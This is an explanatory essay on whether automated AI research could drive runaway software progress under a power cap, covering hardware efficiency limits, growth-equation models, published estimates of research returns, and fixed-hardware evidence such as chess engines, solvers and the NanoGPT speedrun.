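By one estimate, the human brain does about five times as many operations per joule as current chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a figure of 10²⁴ operations for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Spread over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it does roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, compared with Forethought's figure of about 10¹³ for current chips. If chips' efficiency improves 40% a year, they would match the brain around 2030.

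This comparison assumes that one operation in a chip is worth as much as one in a brain, and estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. It is also weak evidence of how efficient hardware can get, because no physical law prevents a chip from being more efficient than a brain. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most of the brain's advantage comes from needing fewer operations to learn, which is a matter of software and data. A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses about five megawatt-hours, and a 100-day training run at 100 megawatts uses more than 40,000 times as much. A fivefold difference in operations per joule explains very little of that gap.

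CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips, has its own efficiency limit. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated it for Epoch AI by adding up the energy it takes to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. They concluded that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency improves 40% a year, chips would reach that limit around 2039, and at 26% a year they would reach it around 2046. The estimate assumes that chip makers keep the same basic kind of transistor, so it doesn't apply to a different technology.

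A more fundamental limit applies to any machine that erases information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a machine can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Running the chip colder doesn't get around this limit, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

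Forethought converts this into operations by counting the bits each one erases. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases 8. Allowing a little extra for intermediate steps gives about 10 erasures per operation, and so a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is about three million times the current figure, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds to six. CMOS can reach only about two of those six, and the other four would need a technology that nobody has yet built at scale.

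If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach this ceiling around 2070, and at 26% a year they would reach it around 2090. The calculation leaves out the energy needed to move data and to keep signals reliable at high speed, so practical machines may fall well short of the ceiling. It also assumes that each operation erases its inputs. Reversible computing would avoid this erasure and could in principle go beyond the Landauer limit. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note and warns that progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

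A slowdown would delay these dates but make a power cap more restrictive in the meantime. If chip efficiency improved by 20% a year, it would take about 29 years to reach the CMOS limit, and a capped company's compute would take almost four years to double even after the company had replaced all its old hardware.

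## The software feedback loop and its threshold

New chips would double the compute of a company with capped power about every two years at best, so a takeoff that lasted months would have to come from better software. Several recent models of such a takeoff start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. It relates the speed of progress to the amount of research and to how hard it is to find the next improvement.

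### The growth equation

Let *A* be the quality of AI software. Forecasters often measure it by efficiency, so *A* doubles when the same chips can do twice as much of the same work. Let *E* be research effort, roughly the number of researchers after allowing for their speed and skill. Chan and colleagues write the rate at which software improves as

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the proportional gain per unit of time:

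*growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β*

λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they never get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given team can manage.

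Software progress from a human team of fixed size therefore slows down whenever β is above 0. To hold the growth rate steady while *A* doubles, a company has to raise *E^λ* by a factor of 2^β, which takes 2^(β/λ) times as many researchers. Since *r* = λ/β, this is 2^(1/*r*). For each doubling of software, the company needs about 1.4 times as many researchers if *r* is 2, twice as many if *r* is 1, and four times as many if *r* is 0.5.

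### Full automation on fixed hardware

Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more researchers on the same chips, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Writing *E = kA*, where *k* is a constant, and substituting gives

*growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)*

The growth rate rises with *A* only if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles the number of researchers, while keeping the growth rate constant takes 2^(1/*r*) times as many. When *r* is above 1, this requirement is less than double, so the extra researchers speed up progress. If *r* is below 1, the company has too few researchers to keep the growth rate constant, and the shortfall grows with every doubling.

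Forethought illustrates this with a company that starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month and whose first two papers double the software's efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. In the slow version, the first three doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, which the growing team writes in 2, 3 and 4.5 months. In the fast version, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, written in 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but *r* is about 0.63 in the slow one and about 1.7 in the fast one.

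The assumption that *E* rises in proportion to *A* is safest when software reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher. When software makes the researchers more capable instead, Chan and colleagues still assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable. Their equation also leaves out data and the compute that experiments need.

### From today's pace to ten times faster

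Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values make *r* about 1.39 and the growth rate proportional to *A*^0.39. Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For the pace of progress to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which makes it about 360 times as good. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the estimated time in which software alone now doubles training efficiency. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. All the doublings together take about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

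The 4.5-month figure is probably too long for the first doubling after full automation, because it reflects research that people still mostly direct. Forethought guesses that the extra researchers would cut the doubling time to a month or two. With an initial doubling time of one month and the same λ and β, the pace would rise tenfold in under four months.

The value of λ errs in the other direction. Models of this kind normally keep λ at or below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. At 1.40, doubling the researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This value probably includes some of the gains from growing compute. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* at 1.39 lowers β to 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months. *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon it does also depends on the difference between λ and β.

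### When r is below 1

Forethought also works through a case with *r* = 0.7, in which software is already doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as good in ten months. In 2025 Forethought very roughly compared this improvement with a year's gain in the capacity of leading AI systems from all sources, including new hardware.

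In the same calculation, software improves about fourfold in the second year and 2.4-fold in the third, and progress continues to slow without ever stopping. If automation begins with a large jump in speed, software can therefore improve rapidly in the first year even when *r* is below 1, though the effect of the jump fades over time.

### Faster than exponential, with or without an asymptote

When *r* is above 1, the doublings in the simple model get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In the example from Chan and colleagues, 4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + …) adds up to about 19 months. The curve has a vertical asymptote, or singularity, at that point. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity, because the model will break down first. He also shows that the asymptote depends on the form of the equation.

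In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Growth is *super-exponential* if it eventually outpaces every exponential. Ord calls it *singular* if it also reaches infinity at a finite date.

| Kind of growth | Time each doubling takes | Example: *dA/dt* proportional to | Infinite at a finite date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slower than exponential | Gets longer | *A*^0.57 (the *r* = 0.7 case) | No |
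| Exponential | Stays the same | *A* | No |
| Super-exponential, not singular | Shrinks, but the total has no limit | *A* log *A* | No |
| Singular | Shrinks so fast that the total is finite | *A*^1.39 (the *r* = 1.39 case) | Yes |

In the third row, the *n*th doubling takes roughly 1/*n* as long as the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so *A* becomes enormous but never reaches infinity in finite time. Growth could take this form if each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the research population. Models that use only powers of *A* can't produce it, so in them all super-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time.

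(Ord writes *r* for the power of *A*, which is 1 + λ − β. His *r* and the ratio λ/β both have their threshold at 1, and in this example they are almost equal because β is so close to 1.)

Rising growth rates don't imply an asymptote. If AI ability grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, ability would rise roughly as *e*^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, and stay finite at every date.

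### Generation time

The equation assumes that AI researchers benefit from each software gain the moment they find it. In practice they may have to train a new model first, so Ord models the loop as a series of steps. The *n*th step takes a generation time *Tₙ* and adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many steps fit in before then.

Ord proves that this happens exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total is infinite. In an early example, from 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers, and so their own speed, with every pass. The first pass takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, so the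 singularity arrives after four years.

Whether a system reaches an asymptote depends much less on the size of each gain than on how quickly its generation times shrink. A system that multiplied its ability by an ever larger factor with each generation would never reach one if its generation times shrank as 1/*n*. Even a system whose gains shrank as 1/*n* would reach one if its generation times shrank slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01.

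If the generation time has a minimum, however short, singular growth is therefore impossible. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be enough.

### Training runs of fixed length

The worked example can be adapted to show roughly what would happen if training runs kept taking three months. The values of λ, β and the starting pace stay the same, but AI researchers benefit from better software only every three months, when a new model finishes training.

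| Months after full automation | Software quality, continuous updates | Software quality, new model every three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | past the asymptote | 110 |
| 30 | past the asymptote | 1,900 |

The asymptote disappears, and the tenfold speed-up comes at about month 27, ten months later than before. Growth is still super-exponential, with software improving 1.4-fold in the first three months and fivefold in the tenth three-month period. This calculation is also generous, since it assumes that every idea found during a training run goes into the model that run produces.

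Developers could shorten the runs, though. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that a company can use a doubling of training efficiency to halve the length of a run instead of training a better model. Suppose software has to double five times before research runs twice as fast. Halving the length of training runs as well takes one more doubling, so the whole loop runs twice as fast after six, a delay of about 20%. With the worked example's λ and β, the number of doublings rises from about 2.6 to 3.6, a delay of about 40%.

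The delay from retraining is much longer if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, software reaches infinity in five months without retraining. With retraining, it takes ten months if the first run lasts 30 days and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the analysis leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better tools for an existing model.

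The real disagreement is over whether generation times can keep shrinking, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. Improving the model through pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would speed up as automation shortened the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off.

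Whether the feedback loop crosses its threshold matters less for safety than it might seem. Ord notes that if automation only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

### How much research can run side by side

The growth equation also implies that any number of researchers can be useful at once. If λ is 0.5, for example, a company could make progress ten times as fast by employing 100 times as many researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. A second factory doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing useful if it writes the same paper as the first. A robot factory also couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers it hired,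 because they have to find, install and test each round of improvements before starting the next.

Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on the number of researchers who can work productively at once. Effective research effort equals the number of researchers or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the ceiling, and he gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

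Two things would keep AI research under such a ceiling. Many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at the same time but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Researchers also need to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results. AI researchers should find this easier than people do, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records directly. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this easier coordination. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a large team can add.

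If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the worked example, keeping the same pace requires 1.65 times as many researchers for each doubling of software, so progress would accelerate only if each doubling raised the ceiling by more than a factor of 1.65.

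Nobody has good estimates of how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. That would show when extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools move that point. Past experience is a poor guide because, he thinks, the shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. He notes that a ceiling on the number of useful AI researchers wouldn't stop each one from getting smarter.

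### Where software runs out

*r* can't stay above 1 forever. Even the best software can get only so much out of a fixed set of chips, and at that limit *r* is zero because more research achieves nothing. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), expects obstacles to bend the curve into an S-shape well before any singularity, but says nobody knows when this would start. Ord adds that progress could stall far below the limits of computation, for example because neural networks are not the best possible design or because the training data leaves out too much.

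Human learning gives a rough estimate of how much more efficient AI training could become. A recent frontier training run used about 100 times the 10²⁴ operations estimated earlier for a lifetime of human learning, so matching a person's efficiency would take fewer than seven doublings, while the tenfold speed-up in the worked example takes 8.5. Forethought assumes in its retraining note that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁹ operations to train, which would leave room for almost 17 doublings before training matched human efficiency. Training could also become more efficient than human learning, and Forethought sees no good reason to think that the limit is only slightly above the first AI systems able to automate AI research.

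The acceleration would weaken well before software reached its limit. If λ − β fell steadily from 0.39 to zero over those 8.5 doublings, software would still become 360 times as good, but the pace of improvement would peak at about three times its starting level.

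## Estimates of the returns to algorithmic research

The *r* of 1.39 in the worked example comes from three fields of AI research. Other estimates are above or below 1, depending mostly on how researchers account for compute.

### How researchers estimate *r*

The growth equation makes it possible to estimate *r* from two trends. If software improves at a steady pace while research effort grows, *E^λ* must be growing exactly as fast as *A^β*. So λ times the growth rate of *E* equals β times the growth rate of *A*, which gives

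*r = λ/β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort*

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples and research effort doubles every year, *r* is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

Chan and colleagues take their central estimates from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill of METR, who studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in 2025. Ho and Whitfill measured software by training efficiency and research effort by the number of papers published in each field. They had only one average rate of progress for each field, so they used a Bayesian method that Ho had developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in 2024. The method starts from a wide range of values for λ and β and gives more weight to those that fit the trend. Chess programs offer much better data, because their ratings show how much they improved from year to year.

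Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, the only field whose 90% interval lies entirely above 1.

Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, the residual connections in language models, which let information skip past layers of a network, owe a lot to work in computer vision. The omission matters only if the neighbouring fields grow at a different rate from the one being measured. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than the AI companies. If so, a measure based on the companies alone overstates the growth of research effort and makes the estimate of *r* too low.

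They also tried estimating research effort from OpenAI's spending and staff after late 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its headcount about 2.3-fold. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it a weight of two-thirds. The natural log of research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Training efficiency grew about threefold a year, a log increase of about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96.

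This result depends heavily on the figure for efficiency growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that range from threefold a year for pretraining to tenfold a year for all the software involved. At tenfold, with the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.

### What changes when compute stops growing

All of these values describe a period in which researchers and compute grew together. If AI takes over research on fixed hardware, only the number of researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill allow for this with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, which here takes the form

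*research effort = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)*

Doubling the researchers while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26. This cuts the returns, *r*, to a third, from 1.9 to 0.63, from 1.2 to 0.4 and from 0.96 to 0.32. Progress would accelerate only if the original *r* were above 3. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models extends above 3, with an upper end of 3.21.

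The formula assumes that enough extra researchers can always make up for missing compute, which favors the software loop. If experiments are strictly necessary, software progress will eventually grow only as fast as the compute for them does, however high *r* is.

Fixed hardware may slow research by limiting which algorithms are worth using, as well as how many experiments researchers can run. Some algorithms, such as the transformer behind today's language models, are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage appears or grows only with a lot of compute. Each increase in hardware has therefore made more ideas worth using, and the usual estimates count all of the resulting gains as gains from research.

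Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.41, so an *r* based on small-scale progress would be less than half of one based on frontier progress. But a company under a power cap would remain at the scale it had already reached, rather than at small scale, and nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve at a large scale that stays fixed for years.

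### Why *r* might be higher

Most estimates cover only pretraining. They leave out post-training, which adapts a model after its main training run, and better scaffolding for using tools. Chan and colleagues add that counting researchers may undervalue gains in ability, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to quantify these effects in early 2025 by adjusting Epoch's estimate for computer vision in five steps.

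| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point: Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Add gains from post-training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new hardware scales to exploit | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. Davidson judged that a doubling of training efficiency, if the company used it to train a better model, was worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers. He based this on small machine-learning experiments, which gave an estimate of 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which gave 2.5. To adjust for the loss of new hardware scales, he compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance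 and found that it doubled every 16 months. Epoch found a doubling time of nine months, so he multiplied *r* by 9/16.

He put the plausible range for his final figure at 0.4 to 3.6, which is consistent with either a rapid explosion or a quick slowdown.

Davidson reduced *r* by only a quarter for the loss of growth in experiment compute, whereas Ho and Whitfill's formula reduces it by two-thirds. If he had used their reduction and kept his other adjustments, his *r* would have been about 0.25. He argued that the most useful experiments are those close in size to a frontier training run. Compute and frontier runs have grown about equally fast, so the number of these experiments researchers can run each year hasn't grown, yet progress continued. If he is right, past progress didn't depend on a growing supply of useful experiments, and a cap would take away less than the budget figures imply.

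### Greenblatt's estimate

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, put the probability that a "software-only singularity" is feasible at roughly 50%. He used the term only for software gains above the trend worth more than a 500-fold increase in compute, or about five years of algorithmic progress.

Greenblatt asked whether doubling the rate at which AI produces research labour would more than double the pace of algorithmic progress. He assumed that each year software improves about 3.5-fold, hardware grows fourfold, and labour grows 1.6-fold after allowing for duplicated work. To weigh compute against labour, he used guesses and poll answers about how much slower researchers would work with a tenth of the compute. He settled on about 2.5 times slower, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6.

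Greenblatt accepted a commenter's correction to his first calculation. With the correction, *r* is about 1.5 when compute grows alongside labour, and 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 when it doesn't. If software improves fourfold a year, the second figure rises to 0.99. Both fixed-compute figures are just below the threshold, but they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency only doubles AI labour. Davidson persuaded him that it does more, because the AI researchers also get smarter. If each doubling of efficiency doubles AI labour twice, 0.9 becomes 1.8. Greenblatt then moved to perhaps 60%.

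If he gave compute a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, his estimate would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from whether one trusts research budgets or researchers' guesses about how well they could work with less compute.

| Estimate | Data | Central *r* | Range | With experiment compute fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers, training efficiency | 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
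| Ho and Whitfill, vision and reinforcement learning | Papers, training efficiency | 1.2 or more | 0.73–2.09 and 0.38–2.71 | 0.4 or more |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Compute spending, headcount | 0.96 | none | 0.32 |
| Greenblatt, corrected | Hardware and labour growth, poll answers | 1.5 | none | 0.9 |
| Davidson | Vision estimate plus judgement | – | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |

Chan and colleagues' central estimates above 1 therefore only weakly support an explosion under a power cap. An explosion would require either that experiment compute matters less than research budgets suggest or that making AI researchers smarter adds a lot to progress, and there is little evidence for either.

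### How strong the loop is today

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. In their model, progress accelerates without growth in compute or staff if the product of three quantities is above 1: the returns to research, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with software efficiency.

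Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one. On the available data, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would make research four times as productive, while a 9% gain would make it 2.4 times as productive. At 9%, the loop would have about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that it is getting stronger.

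Both numbers are uncertain. The 15% threshold would be 30% if the returns to research were half as high as estimated. The 9% depends on staff reports, which are weak evidence of how fast a company as a whole is moving. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a demanding definition of a fourfold gain. The company would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour. Redwood thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic has reached that point. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from the eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. But he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him.

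Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He builds on the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam stresses that real research is much harder than benchmarks, and he reads OpenAI's data as showing a weak loop. He saw no sign of acceleration when he published in late September, but he says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

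METR's November assessment of Anthropic found a 1.9-fold acceleration on the company's own version of the ECI, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic's own estimates were lower. According to thezvi, the company reported a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later about 1.7-fold with Haiku 5.5. None of these estimates reached the doubling in Anthropic's safety policy. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

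### Whether the measures conflict

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose the loop has a strength *s*, where 1 is the level at which it sustains itself. Each unit of progress that comes from extra chips and staff then leads to *s* more units, which lead to *s*² more, and so on. If *s* is below 1 and stays constant, the total settles at

*pace = pace without the loop ÷ (1 − s)*

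The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply an *s* of about 0.6, so the loop would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast. Naam's imply an *s* of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's 1.9-fold acceleration implies an *s* of 0.47, or 0.42 if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimates. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 implies an *s* of 0.23 to 0.67.

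METR's result is therefore compatible with the claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but it is hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate, at least for Anthropic. Naam did not have the data on unreleased models that METR used.

The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that progress has settled at its new pace, which would take time, so the loop may be stronger than the measured speed-up suggests. The loop could also be weaker, because a company gets a one-time boost when its staff first adopt a useful tool, and for a year or so that boost looks like a lasting speed-up in the data.

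METR's measurements also have problems. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. METR also says it might be underestimating the acceleration if automation spreads to more research tasks. It found no significant bottlenecks, but only for the next 12 months, and it is not confident in that finding because it changed its view several times during the investigation.

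Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that scores on easy-to-check tasks rise quickly because developers train models directly on those tasks. He doubts that this progress carries over to the rest of research, and cites a trial in which AI agents received the research questions from unpublished conference submissions without seeing the papers. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at recognising when an approach had failed.

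Cunningham and colleagues allow for something similar, which they call a growth spurt. If two necessary steps each use half of a company's compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the same work takes 55% as much compute as before. Further improvements to that step can't bring the total below 50%. Progress would therefore speed up for a while and then drop back to its earlier pace, unless AI also learned to improve the other step.

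In the same model, the loop multiplies the progress that comes from adding chips and staff, and METR took its measurements while Anthropic was adding both. If a power cap halved the contribution from added chips and staff, the pace of progress would eventually halve too, even if the loop stayed as strong as it is today. If chips and staff stopped growing entirely, a loop with *s* below 1 could only slow the decline in the rate of progress.

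## What software progress on fixed hardware has looked like

Most of the evidence on how fast software improves on fixed hardware comes from running programs of different ages on the same machine. This holds hardware fixed only for the test, since the newer programs were usually developed on much better computers. A power cap would also limit the hardware developers use, which is a harder condition. If a new program runs well on an old computer, that computer could always have done more, but programmers with only old computers might never have found the program.

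### New programs on old machines

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 2020 the astrophysicist Michael Hippke calculated that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would reach the same level on a 100-megahertz PC from 1994. By his estimate, better software had improved computer chess as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would have. But Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by playing thousands of games between the old and new versions on volunteers' computers, which together provide far more compute than any chess programmer had in 1994.

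Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that software had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware. In chess they contributed about equally, though her data were noisy. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of *r* from chess alongside those from AI. The chess estimate is 0.83, a little below the threshold.

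Solvers, the programs that companies use for problems such as scheduling aircraft, have also improved over decades. Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 and 2020. Hardware had become about 20 times faster over that period. Better algorithms gave a further speedup of about 9 times on linear programs, or 12% a year, and about 50 times on mixed-integer programs, or 22% a year. In mixed-integer programs, some quantities have to be whole numbers. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider did a similar comparison in 2020 of SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They ran new solvers on a computer about 20 years old and old solvers on a new one, and concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware.

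These rates are far below the near-tripling per year that Epoch estimated for language models. AI is a younger field and its researchers' hardware grew much faster, so we can't tell from this comparison which factor explains the gap.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with about 124 million parameters, as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The model has to reach a set loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Anyone can submit faster code, and each accepted submission becomes the new record.

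| Date | Record | Main source of the gains since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | People, mostly using published methods |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | People, with more new ideas |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | People, with AI agents sharing credit for a few records |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Earlier entries to 79.7 seconds, then an automated system |

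The record time for the NanoGPT speedrun halved almost four times in the first eight months. Over the next 17 months it fell only 2.3-fold, or about 1.8-fold a year. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025. Because the GPUs never changed, the energy per run fell about as fast, from 4.2 kilowatt-hours to about 0.12 at 700 watts per GPU.

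METR (2026), with Claude's help, classified the source of each idea in the 77 records up to March. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Methods taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and ideas that originated in the speedrun for only 1.6, or about 1.3-fold a year. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with other people's research, often done on far more hardware.

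The newer ideas can still be important. Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training), came out of the third record, and developers have since used it in large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. This shows that people outside companies with huge clusters can also find methods that work at the frontier.

Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that nearly all of the speedrun's gains come from doing fewer operations. Everything else, including better use of the GPUs, contributes a factor of only about 1.1. That is encouraging for a company under a power cap, because GPU utilisation is already close to its ceiling. The paper also estimates that progress on models of this size has been about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, well below the usual estimates for frontier models. The gains look similar on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but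 Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects some of the tricks not to work at larger scales.

Other calculations give different rates because they count different things. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year. Computation became roughly ten times cheaper over that period, which leaves about 1.8-fold a year from other sources, including better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post whose author claims no expertise, estimates that learning algorithms have improved perhaps tenfold in total since 2018, apart from the transformer itself.

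### AI agents with a fixed set of GPUs

By March 2026 the official history listed four speedrun records as joint work by an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate improvements, much like recent human entries. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. The teams behind the agents didn't disclose how much compute they used, how many attempts failed or how much people guided the work. In June the company Recursive reported in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that its automated system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

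Another track of the speedrun counts training steps instead of time, and lets contributors change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 agents made about 10,000 runs on this track in two weeks of May, using some 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

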